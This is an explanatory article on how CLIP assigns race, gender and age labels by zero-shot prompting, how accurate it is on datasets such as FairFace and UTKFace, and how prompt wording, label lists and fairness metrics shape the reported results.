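# How accurately CLIP labels people by race, gender and age, and how prompt wording changes the result

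## How does CLIP assign a demographic label it was never trained to assign?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, and comparing a picture's list with a text's list gives a score for how well the two match. A user can sort pictures into categories of their choice by writing a short description of each, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP then assigns each picture to the category with the best score. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the categories.

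The categories can also be races, genders or age bands. Some researchers run CLIP on such lists to find out how accurate it is and whose faces it gets wrong, while others just want the labels. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) used CLIP to label the race and gender of computer-generated faces while testing a way to make generated crowds more diverse. Although CLIP is an old model, both image generators in that study, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, still run the user's text through a CLIP encoder.

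OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions, and never trained it on a dataset of faces labeled by race, gender and age. CLIP assigns demographic labels through the same matching procedure, which helps explain much of what looks odd in its accuracy figures.

### Training on captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder takes a picture and returns a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding (768 numbers in the larger version, ViT-L/14). The text encoder takes a short text and returns an embedding of the same length. The embeddings are meaningless at the start of training, which aims to make the embedding of a picture point in roughly the same direction as the embedding of a text that describes it.

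Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They drew up 500,000 search queries, looked for pairs whose text contained one of them, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query so that no single subject would dominate. The text in each pair is whatever accompanied the image online. The paper's example caption, "Pepper the aussie pup", gives a dog's name, breed and rough age but leaves out its colour, its sex and everything in the background.

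Training is a matching exercise. Each step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, computes all the embeddings, and compares every image with every text, which makes about a billion combinations. Only 32,768 of those are real pairs. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training then adjusts both encoders so that the similarities of the real pairs go up relative to all the others. Written out for a batch of N pairs, with v for image embeddings and t for text embeddings, the quantity that training tries to make small is

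$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\cos(v_i,t_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\cos(v_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\cos(v_j,t_i)}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption i. If both were 1 for every i, the loss would be zero.

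The model learns the scale s along with its other parameters. Many papers instead divide by a "temperature", which is 1/s. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) describes CLIP's temperature as starting at 0.07 and settling at 0.01, so the scale rises from about 14 to 100, the cap set by Radford and colleagues. The scale has a large effect on how confident the labels appear.

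The loss formula has no term for race, gender or age. An encoder lowers the loss by learning whatever helps it tell one caption in the batch from the other 32,767, such as a dog's breed.

### From a list of prompts to a label

Radford and colleagues point out that each training step already resembles a classification problem, one with 32,768 classes, a single picture in each, and captions for class names. Zero-shot classification keeps the left-hand fraction from the formula and replaces the batch of captions with a list that the user writes. To label race, the steps go like this:

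1. The user writes one prompt for each category. The default template in the CLIP paper is "A photo of a {label}.", which resembles an online caption more than a bare word does. For race, that might give "a photo of a Black person", "a photo of a White person" and so on.
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. This only has to happen once, however many pictures there are.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
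4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each prompt.
5. It multiplies each similarity by the scale, 100.
6. It applies the softmax function: raise e to the power of each scaled number, then divide each result by the sum of them all. This produces positive numbers that add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities.
7. The prompt with the highest number supplies the label.

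Suppose a label list has three entries and the similarities for some photograph come out at 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24. (The numbers are invented, but they are of a realistic size.)

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a Latino person | 0.26 | 26 | 67% |
| a photo of a Middle Eastern person | 0.25 | 25 | 24% |
| a photo of a White person | 0.24 | 24 | 9% |

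The output is "Latino", with apparently fair confidence, although the three similarities are nearly the same. Without the scale, the softmax would have turned them into 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 percent. With the scale CLIP had at the start of training, the result would have been about 38, 33 and 29 percent. The confidence in the last column comes much more from the factor of 100 than from any large difference in how well the prompts fit the picture. Mager and colleagues describe the effect of a low temperature as winner-takes-all.

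The best match reaches only 0.26 on a scale that goes up to 1, which is normal for CLIP. *CLIPScore* (2021), a method for grading image captions by their CLIP similarity, multiplies the raw values by 2.5 to spread them over the range from zero to one, and reports no negative raw values in four collections of captions. The usable range is therefore narrow and well below 1. Part of the reason is the modality gap. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, so even a picture and its own caption are some distance apart.

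Only the gaps between similarities affect the probabilities, and a small gap can make a large difference. At a scale of 100, a lead of 0.01 makes one label about 2.7 times as probable as another. A lead of 0.02 makes it about 7 times as probable, and a lead of 0.05 almost 150 times. An example on the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP* compares a diagram with the prompts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", and the probabilities are 99.3, 0.4 and 0.3 percent. These figures imply that the similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 higher than for "a dog". In another example on the same page, with 100 labels, "snake" gets 65 percent and "turtle" 12 percent from a lead of less than 0.02.

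Those objects look nothing like each other. There is no reason to expect leads that large between two neighbouring race categories, and a small change can reverse a small lead. If different wording raised the middle similarity in the table from 0.25 to 0.27, the label would switch to "Middle Eastern" at 71 percent, with the same photograph and the same model. This arithmetic shows that rewording could change a label, but how often it does so in practice has to be measured.

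Scaling and softmax change the gaps between the labels' scores but never the order of the labels. Accuracy depends only on that order, so it counts a picture the same way whether CLIP's top label led by a small margin or a large one.

A high probability means that a label fits the picture better than the others on the list, not that it fits well. If a photograph of an empty car park has similarities of 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14 to the three prompts, the probabilities are again 67, 24 and 9 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities. The procedure has no built-in way to return "none of these" or "cannot tell". The user can write a prompt for that, but it competes on the same terms as the rest. In the study of generated crowds by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, the label list had four races, so every face was labelled as one of the four. Radford and colleagues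 wrote when they released the model that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result".

The list of prompts also determines which labels CLIP can assign. Adding a fourth prompt with a similarity of 0.28 to the example image would cut the probability of "Latino" from 67 to 11 percent, and CLIP would assign the new label instead. The relative odds of the three original labels would not change.

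### Where the demographic words come from

CLIP can label people by race only if its text encoder has learned to place "a photo of a Black person" near pictures of Black people. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), an audit of social bias in CLIP and similar models, stresses that training never gives the model explicit demographic labels, so any demographic signal has to come from the captions. The paper adds that the most common kinds of caption dominate what the model learns.

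People who caption photographs often have no reason to mention race. A wedding picture might carry the couple's names and the place, and a news photograph might have "minister arrives for talks". But captions sometimes do mention it, as in "Black women in engineering" or "portrait of an elderly Indian farmer". Matching such a caption to its picture during training rewards the encoders for connecting the words to something visible. That could be the face, but it could also be clothing, the setting or the style of photography, since anything that goes along with the caption will lower the loss.

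So CLIP probably didn't learn the three traits equally well. Ordinary English marks gender all the time, through first names and words like "woman", "boy", "his" and "grandmother", and CLIP very likely learned a lot from this. Age comes up too, but mostly in loose words such as "baby", "teenager" or "elderly". Test sets use age ranges instead. *D3G* (Hickmon, 2025), a study that tries to improve CLIP's labels with the help of generated images, includes the prompt "A photo of a 30-39 year old doctor", and hardly anybody captions a picture like that. People mention race the least consistently of the three, much more on some occasions and for some groups than for others.

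This is an inference from how captions work. OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot count how often the word "White" or "Asian" describes a person.

A wrong label can therefore have two causes. The image encoder may fail to separate the groups, in which case no prompt will help. Or the image embeddings may separate them well enough, but the prompt's text embedding is in the wrong place because its words have other uses in captions. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled image embeddings without any prompts, can help distinguish the two. If the probe does well where prompts do badly, the image embeddings contain the information but the prompts don't pick it out.

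### The trait as class and the trait as grouping

Studies of "demographic bias in CLIP" address two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether CLIP correctly predicts a demographic trait, such as race, gender or age band, from a face. In this case the trait is the class, and its values are the labels CLIP chooses from. The second is whether CLIP recognises something else, such as an occupation or an object, equally well for different groups of people. In this case the trait is used only to group the test images and never appears in a prompt.

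*FACET* (2023), a benchmark from Meta, uses demographic traits to group its results. Human annotators assigned people in photographs to one of 52 categories, mostly occupations and activities, and separately recorded each person's apparent gender, age and skin tone. CLIP then had to pick the category. It recognised nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when annotators perceived them as having more stereotypically female attributes, and dancers 21.7 points more often. It recognised gardeners 16.4 points more often when annotators perceived them as male. These large gaps matter to anyone who searches or filters pictures by occupation. But CLIP never assigned a gender label in this test, so the results don't measure how accurately it would assign one.

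*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) tested both how CLIP labels people's gender and how its labels for scenes vary with people's ancestry. The photographs showed 1,981 people who had agreed to take part and had reported their own pronouns and ancestry. Given 16 gender-related prompts, CLIP assigned a gender-neutral label to people who use he/him at a rate of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people who use she/her. When labeling scenes, CLIP was more likely to label a setting as rural if the person in it had African or Asian ancestry.

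How well CLIP recognises a person's profession is a poor guide to how well it labels their demographics. On the same 2,000 photographs of people at work, Hickmon found that CLIP named the profession correctly about 95 percent of the time but chose the correct race from a list of seven less than half the time with every wording tried. A change that helps with one task can also harm the other. Bias Prompts, one of the debiasing methods that Al Sahili and colleagues tested, alters text embeddings so that pairs like "male doctor" and "female doctor" become nearly identical. This is useful for recognising doctors regardless of gender, but it would leave CLIP unable to label gender reliably, because the two prompts would score almost the same on every picture.

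The labels evaluated here are always demographic ones: race, gender or age. Results are also compared across demographic groups, because a gender label can be right more often for one race than for another.

### The test images

CLIP's measured accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, using generated faces and a list of four races, report 95.3 percent accuracy on race and 99.9 percent on gender, far higher than Hickmon's results on real photographs with seven races. The shorter list explains some of the difference. Generated faces may also be unusually easy to label, because the generators take CLIP text embeddings as input and could be drawing the features that CLIP associates with the words. Most of the evidence on real people comes from three collections.

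FairFace is the most important of these datasets, and Radford and colleagues used it in the original CLIP paper. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled its 108,501 face images, most of them from Flickr, because existing collections consisted largely of White faces. Each face is labelled with one of two genders, one of nine age bands (0–2, 3–9, then ten-year bands up to 70 and over) and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The labels are the judgements of paid annotators, not self-reports. Tests of CLIP often use only the 10,954 validation images, which are only roughly balanced by race, with 2,085 White faces and 1,209 Middle Eastern faces.

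Two features of FairFace affect how to interpret a score on it. First, the images are cropped to the face, so they give CLIP almost none of the clothing and surroundings that captions tend to describe. Second, Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced the races by adjusting how many pictures came from each country, and they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. Race and place of origin are therefore partly correlated in the dataset, and a model could label some faces correctly from cues that have more to do with where a photograph was taken than with the face.

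*UTKFace*, from the AICIP imaging research group at the University of Tennessee, holds over 20,000 faces, each labeled with an exact age from 0 to 116, one of two genders and one of five race codes: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others. An algorithm estimated these labels and a human annotator checked them. Race is easier to get right than on FairFace because the list is shorter and does not separate East Asian from Southeast Asian faces. No natural caption corresponds to "Others", which includes Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so a tester has to invent a prompt or leave those images out. Scores on UTKFace and FairFace are not directly comparable.

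IdenProf was built to train systems to recognise professionals by the way they dress, not for demographic research. It contains 11,000 pictures of chefs, doctors, engineers, farmers, firefighters, judges, mechanics, pilots, police officers and waiters, with 200 pictures of each profession in the test set. Unlike the other two collections, it shows people in uniform or at work, which gives CLIP much more information than a cropped face does. It has no race labels for individual pictures, so Hickmon added them with a classifier trained on FairFace. A race score on IdenProf therefore measures how often CLIP agrees with that classifier.

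IdenProf is also lopsided. By its makers' count, 80.6 percent of the people in it are male and 91.1 percent are White. If the added labels match that count, a program that always answered "White" would score about 91 percent on race. It would score about 19 percent on the validation portion of FairFace.

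## How accurate is CLIP on race, gender and age?

On ordinary photographs of whole faces, CLIP gets gender right about 95 percent of the time and picks the right age band a little more than half the time. Its published accuracy on race ranges from about a third to over 95 percent for the same model, mostly because researchers set up their tests differently.

### The 2021 test on FairFace

When OpenAI released CLIP, Radford and colleagues tested it on FairFace and gave separate results for White faces and for the other six races grouped together. They compared zero-shot CLIP with three classifiers that had learned from labelled faces:

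- a linear probe on CLIP, here a logistic regression that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input
- the same kind of probe on a large network trained on Instagram pictures
- FairFace's own model, a neural network that Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on their photographs

All figures are percentages of faces classified correctly.

| Classifier | Race: White faces | Race: all others | Gender: White faces | Gender: all others | Age: White faces | Age: all others |
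|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.3 | 91.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 93.4 | 92.8 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| FairFace's own model | 93.7 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| Linear probe on the Instagram network | 90.8 | 87.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |

The gender result is impressive. CLIP never trained on a collection of faces labelled by gender, yet it beat FairFace's own model by 1.7 points on White faces and 2.8 points on the others. It was also consistent across groups:

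| Zero-shot CLIP, gender | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 96.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 96.8 |
| Women | 97.1 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 96.4 |

The figures differ by only three points, from 95.3 percent for White women to 98.3 percent for Indian women and Middle Eastern men. Gender classifiers can do far worse. Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained their network on LFWA+, an older collection of mostly White faces, and tested it on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. It correctly labelled the gender of 97 percent of Black men but only 43 percent of Black women.

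The race columns almost certainly count only whether a face was placed on the right side of a line between White and non-White, so a Black face labeled "Indian" counts as correct. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) scored race this way to make its figures comparable with earlier ones. This reading also fits the results in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023), which trained a linear probe on CLIP embeddings to predict FairFace's race labels. The probe got 71 percent right with one version of CLIP and 74 percent with another. Those versions were smaller, but size is unlikely to explain a jump from 74 to 93 percent.

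The 75.4 percent for FairFace's own model comes from a table by Kärkkäinen and Joo. According to a note in the table, the test used four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian). The probe's 17-point lead on non-White faces therefore probably compares an easier test with a harder one, so it is poor evidence that CLIP's embeddings are better for classifying race.

Two-way scoring also makes a high overall score easy to reach. About 81 percent of FairFace's validation images are of people not labelled White, so a program that always answered "not White" would score 81 percent. Weighting zero-shot CLIP's two race figures by the same proportions gives about 85 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures, is about 75 percent for CLIP and 50 percent for the program that always answers "not White".

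### Prompts compared with a linear probe

Zero-shot CLIP and the linear probe classify the same image embeddings, but zero-shot CLIP compares them with the text embeddings of the prompts, while the probe learns the boundary between labels from labelled faces. On White faces, zero-shot CLIP was 58.3 percent accurate and the probe was 93.4 percent accurate. The image embeddings therefore contain the information needed to tell most White faces from the rest, but classifying with the prompts does not make good use of it.

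Accuracy on the other faces also rose, from 91.3% to 92.8%, which a lower cutoff alone can't explain. If CLIP had kept the same ranking of faces from less White to more White, lowering the cutoff could have corrected errors on White faces, but it couldn't have improved accuracy on the others. The original prompts must therefore also have ranked some faces in the wrong order.

In one test of gender labeling, the cutoff was most of the problem. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of CLIP on 11,299 front-facing photographs from Adience, a collection of Flickr pictures. On full faces, accuracy ranged from 92.2 to 95.5 percent. The researchers then cropped the same photographs to the area around the eyes. For each image, they subtracted its similarity to the female prompt from its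 similarity to the male prompt and used zero as the cutoff, labeling the image "male" if the result was higher.

With ViT-L/14, the best of the three versions, this method labelled 98.8 percent of men and 54.9 percent of women correctly. The scores for women's eyes were too high, and many were above zero, the cutoff for labelling someone a man. A better cutoff, chosen using separate labelled images, raised accuracy for women to 87.6 percent and lowered it for men to 82.5 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 75.6 to 85.3 percent. A classifier trained on the embeddings did only slightly better, at 85.9 percent.

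Even after training, about 14 percent of the eye images still get the wrong label. CLIP did better on women's full faces shrunk to a quarter of their size than on eye crops at the original size, so low resolution isn't the main reason for the trouble with women's eyes. The scores for men's and women's eyes overlap more than the scores for their faces, and no cutoff can separate the two sexes by their eyes.

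Training on labelled examples improves CLIP's accuracy on seven races much less than the 2021 table suggests. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports 64.2 percent for zero-shot CLIP on FairFace's seven races. The probes that Ali and colleagues trained reached 71 to 74 percent, so they still mislabelled more than a quarter of the faces. FairFace's own classifier reached 72 percent. If the figures are comparable, training fixes perhaps a fifth to a quarter of zero-shot CLIP's errors.

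The prompts cause most of CLIP's errors in telling White faces from all others. But when CLIP has to name one of seven races, most of the errors remain after training, and better prompts alone probably can't remove them.

Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels in the dataset rather than from CLIP. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three paid workers and accepted a label if two of them agreed. If all three disagreed, they asked three more workers, and they discarded the image if those didn't agree. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where that model's answer differed from the label. This process removed the faces that people found hardest to label, but a two-to-one vote can still produce a doubtful label.

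A dedicated classifier is also less accurate on the same categories. On the photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, FairFace's own model correctly labelled 93 percent of White faces and 82 percent of Black faces, but only 38 percent of Southeast Asian faces and 25 percent of Latino faces. It was trained on pictures chosen to balance all of these categories.

### Why age is hard

Training doesn't raise age accuracy much either. In the 2021 test, the CLIP probe reached 63 to 64 percent and FairFace's own model about 60. Ali and colleagues got 60 to 62 percent. *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025), which describes a tool for measuring who appears in films, reports 62.3 percent for a trained classifier built on CLIP, compared with 97.5 percent for gender. These different classifiers all score within a few points of each other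 on age, probably because the task itself is hard.

FairFace divides age into nine bands, most of them ten years wide. A person of 29 and a person of 30 belong to different bands, although nobody can reliably tell them apart in a photograph. A simple calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose that people's ages spread evenly across a ten-year band, that an estimate is never off by more than ten years, and that the size of the error doesn't depend on where in the band the person falls. If the estimate is off by four years, it stays in the right band for six out of every ten people and crosses a border for the other four. In general,

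$$P(\text{correct band}) = 1-\frac{\text{average error in years}}{10}$$

An average error of four years therefore gives 60 percent, close to the trained classifiers' scores. So a classifier can score 60 percent with fairly good guesses. The trained classifiers' errors may not average four years, though, because real errors are sometimes larger and the youngest and oldest bands have different widths.

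The labels used as correct answers are also guesses. FairFace's age labels record how old someone looked to the workers who labeled the photos, and a worker can mistake a 41-year-old for someone in their thirties as easily as a model can.

Some ages are harder to label than others. On photographs from outside FairFace, the FairFace model chose the right age band for 80 percent of children under ten, 68 percent of people from 10 to 29, 43 percent from 30 to 49 and 46 percent from 50 up. Children's ages are easier to label, even though their bands (0–2 and 3–9) are narrower than adults', because faces change so fast in childhood. The same model was worse at labeling gender in children, getting it right for 83 percent of those under ten and for about 94 percent or more of every older group.

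All these tests use exact-band scoring, which counts every wrong band equally. For someone whose correct band is 30–39, a prediction of 40–49 is as much an error as a prediction of 70 or over. Within-one-band scoring also accepts the bands next to the correct one, so only the prediction of 70 or over would be an error. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, a classifier with 60 percent exact accuracy would score 100 percent within one band.

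That makes within-one-band scoring more informative about serious mistakes, but also very lenient. A program that always answered "30–39" would be marked right for everyone between 20 and 49. If all nine bands were equally common, random guessing would score about 31 percent, compared with 11 percent on exact scoring. A high score on this measure therefore means little unless it is compared with a baseline like these.

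Researchers can also measure accuracy on age by the average error in years, which doesn't require age bands. *VLAgeBench* (2026), a test of age estimation by larger vision-language models, uses this measure and notes that zero-shot methods based on CLIP often have larger errors than networks trained to estimate age.

Wider age bands help, but classifiers still make many errors. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of generated faces, tested FairFace's classifier on 2,052 real faces using five age bands, some of them twenty years wide. The classifier got 72 percent right, and two others got 57 and 52 percent.

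CLIP's zero-shot age scores in 2021 were 7 to 9 points below those of the probe on the same embeddings. This may be partly because captions rarely use age ranges. Zero-shot classification also treats the nine age bands as unrelated labels, so it doesn't use the fact that 40–49 comes between 30–39 and 50–59.

### Why race figures differ so much

The table below lists zero-shot results for OpenAI's CLIP, from lowest to highest. The IdenProf figure is for prompts that mention only race. It is the average of the seven per-group accuracies in *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024), a longer account of Hickmon's experiment. The two-race figure is the weighted total from the 2021 test.

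RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) and BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild) are datasets for testing face recognition systems across four racial groups. The RFW results come from *VariFace* (2024), a paper on generating training images, and *Mitigating Bias with Words* (Chettaoui, Damer and Boutros, 2025), which is also the source of the BFW result.

| Test images | Races on the list | Accuracy on race |
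|---|---|---|
| IdenProf, people at work | 7 | about 35% |
| FairFace, cropped faces | 7 | 64.2% |
| FairFace, cropped faces | 6 | 70.7% |
| FairFace, cropped faces | 2 | about 85% |
| BFW | 4 | 87.9% |
| RFW | 4 | 92.6% and 92.8% |
| Computer-generated faces | 4 | 95.3% |

*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* shows the effect of the label list most clearly, because it reports FairFace results with both seven and six race categories. Merging East Asian and Southeast Asian into one category raised CLIP's score by 6.5 points. It also raised the score of FairFace's own classifier from 72 to 77.7, so the distinction is hard for more than just CLIP.

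CLIP isn't always more accurate when it has fewer categories to choose from. It scores higher with the four races in RFW than with just White and non-White in FairFace. How similar the categories are seems to matter more. FairFace contains many Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which CLIP has to distinguish from White ones to separate White from non-White. RFW and BFW have no category for either group, and CLIP labels 97 to 98 percent of their White faces correctly. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also dropped these two groups from their test on generated faces, because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with others. That is reasonable if a study only needs four groups, but the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how CLIP would label the people left out.

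Scoring rules can also bias a comparison. In the *VariFace* test, CLIP scored 92.6 percent on RFW, and DeepFace, a face-analysis library, scored 82.6 percent. DeepFace can also answer "Latino Hispanic" or "Middle Eastern". RFW has neither category, so *VariFace* converted both answers to "Indian". DeepFace would therefore be marked wrong if it labelled a White face "Middle Eastern", an answer CLIP could not give. This could partly explain why DeepFace scored 79.6 percent on White faces while CLIP scored 97.1 percent.

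The images also differ. The clothing and equipment in IdenProf's pictures may help CLIP identify race or may shift the embedding towards something unrelated to race, and an image generator may exaggerate the features of the race that the researchers asked for.

The datasets also got their correct answers from different sources. People labelled FairFace, the labels for the generated faces came from the instructions given to the image generator, and a classifier trained on FairFace labelled IdenProf. FairFace's own classifier is only about 72 percent accurate on seven races, even on FairFace images. Some of the CLIP answers counted as mistakes on IdenProf could therefore be correct, because the classifier gave those images the wrong label.

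CLIP's accuracy can differ even between two photo collections that use the same list of racial groups. Chettaoui and colleagues used the label "African" for both collections and found that CLIP correctly labelled 87.7 percent of the African faces in RFW but only 64 percent of the Black faces in BFW. This may be because "African" poorly describes many people in BFW, or because the photographs differ in some other way. Neither number alone is a reliable measure of CLIP's accuracy on Black people.

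A trained model can score well above 74 percent on other pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a version of CLIP that researchers trained further on race and ethnicity labels. It reached 87.3 percent on their test images, and two of its best categories were Latino and Middle Eastern, which produce many errors in other tests. The researchers left images on which annotators disagreed out of the training set, and they adjusted CLIP's image encoder as well as adding a classifier on top. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from clearer labels, different photographs or the additional training, but the result suggests that FairFace and simple probes are partly responsible for the ceiling in the low seventies.

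### CLIP-style models since 2021

Newer models trained in a similar way have not consistently improved on these scores. Gadre and colleagues built DataComp to find out which collections of images and captions produce the best CLIP-style models when the training code and amount of computation are fixed. They ran the FairFace and UTKFace tests on their two best large models, one trained on filtered web data and the other on web data combined with four additional collections.

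| Training data | FairFace: race | FairFace: gender | FairFace: age | UTKFace: race | UTKFace: gender | UTKFace: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web data | 86.4 | 91.7 | 34.3 | 86.2 | 93.8 | 39.5 |
| Web data plus four collections | 76.5 | 93.9 | 33.8 | 86.1 | 95.5 | 38.6 |

The filtered-data model scores 79.2 percent on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, compared with 75.5 percent for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size. On FairFace, its accuracy is about 5 points lower than the 2021 results on gender, with wider gaps between groups, and about 20 points lower on age. The race figures again use the two-way split, in which a program that always answered "not White" would score 81 percent. The model with the additional collections scores lower than that.

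Privacy measures may explain some of this, because the DataComp team blurred the faces it detected in its web data. The filtered-data model still labels faces far better than chance, and the researchers suggest that it learned from faces the detector missed, from the surroundings, or from skin colour. Blurring is a less convincing explanation for the age scores, because the model trained on the additional collections, which contained unblurred faces, did no better on age. The age prompts may have suited these models badly, in which case the embeddings could hold more information about age than the scores reflect.

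Chettaoui and colleagues compared CLIP with two successors of similar size, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, using a single template, "A photo of a {label} person." OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the version they tested was trained on about two billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million. CLIP is trained to pick out an image's caption from all the captions in a batch, while Google's SigLIP is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or not.

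| Model | RFW: African | RFW: Asian | RFW: Caucasian | RFW: Indian | BFW: Black | BFW: Asian | BFW: White | BFW: Indian | BFW: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.7 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 64.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 90.8 | 98.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 96.0 | 93.7 | 97.4 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| SigLIP | 92.7 | 82.1 | 96.8 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 83.7 | 98.9 | 82.8 | 95.1 |

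CLIP, the oldest model, is still the most accurate on gender. On race, OpenCLIP does much better than CLIP on Black faces and somewhat worse on Asian and Indian ones, so overall it is level with CLIP on RFW and 3.5 points ahead on BFW. SigLIP has the lowest average on every test, mainly because it often mislabels Asian and Indian faces. Different prompts might well change the ranking, since a template may match one model's training captions better than another's.

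The differences on gender nearly disappear when simple classifiers are trained on the models' features. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports that these classifiers get gender right about 99.9 percent of the time on AgeDB, another collection of faces, for CLIP, OpenCLIP and most of the other models tested.

Many current systems answer a written question about a picture in words, without comparing the picture to a list of prompts. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images, audio and video: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. All four date from 2025 and three are small, so they don't represent the strongest systems of late 2026. The pictures came from two versions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos made for fairness testing.

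The models scored between 94 and 99 percent on gender, except for Phi-4, which scored 95.4 percent on the first version but 48.8 percent on the second, no better than chance. Phi-4 used the same SigLIP image encoder both times, so the failure may lie in how the model turned the encoder's output into an answer.

The models still had trouble estimating age in years, even though Elobaid accepted any answer within five years of the correct one. Accuracy ranged from 32.5 to 54.2 percent on the first version of the collection and from 42.8 to 63.1 percent on the second. The models were least accurate on older people. For people aged 70 and over in the first version, Qwen was right 8 percent of the time and Gemini, the best of the four models, 40 percent. With 120 pictures per group, Gemini's figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

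All the models except Gemini also tended to give ages in multiples of five. Phi-4's most common answer for people aged 18 to 29 was 30, given about half the time. The five-year rule counts that answer as correct for a 27-year-old, but FairFace's age bands would count it as wrong for everyone in the group.

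## How is a gap between groups measured, and what can each measure hide?

A model that is 92 percent accurate overall may be about 92 percent accurate for every group, or 98 percent accurate for one group and 79 percent for another. Researchers measure such differences in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model because each measure averages over something or leaves something out.

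### The measures

In the formulas below, y is the correct label according to the dataset and ŷ is the label the model assigns. C is the number of labels and K is the number of groups. Ā is the unweighted average of the groups' accuracies, and p_g(c) is the share of group g that receives label c.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Per-group accuracy | $A_g=P(\hat y=y\mid g)$ | How often the model is right about people in group g |
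| Recall for a label | $P(\hat y=c\mid y=c)$ | How many of the people who belong to c get the label c |
| Precision for a label | $P(y=c\mid \hat y=c)$ | How often the label c is right when the model assigns it |
| Accuracy gap | $A_g-A_h$ | How far one group is behind another |
| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_g A_g$ | How well the model does on the group it handles worst |
| Standard deviation across groups | $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_g (A_g-\bar A)^2}$ | How widely the groups' accuracies spread around their average |
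| Balanced accuracy | $\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_c P(\hat y=c\mid y=c)$ | How accurate the model is if every class counts equally |
| Demographic parity difference | $\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_c \lvert p_g(c)-p_h(c)\rvert$ | How differently the model distributes its labels in two groups |
| Max Skew | $\dfrac{\max(p_g(c),\,p_h(c))}{\min(p_g(c),\,p_h(c))}-1$ | How much more often, in relative terms, one group gets a label |

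With more than two groups, the accuracy gap usually means the difference between the best and worst groups, which ignores all the groups in between. The standard deviation uses every group, but it can hide one group's low accuracy. If thirteen groups score 97 percent and one scores 90, the standard deviation is only 1.9 points, although the error rate for the last group is more than three times as high. Neither measure shows whether a model is accurate, since a classifier that gets 60 percent of every group right scores zero on both.

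The last two measures in the table depend only on which labels the model assigns, not on whether those labels are correct. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them, the demographic parity difference, to check whether CLIP assigns occupations to men and women at different rates. This measure makes less sense when the labels are themselves demographic, because a perfect gender classifier would label all women and no men "woman", which is the largest difference possible.

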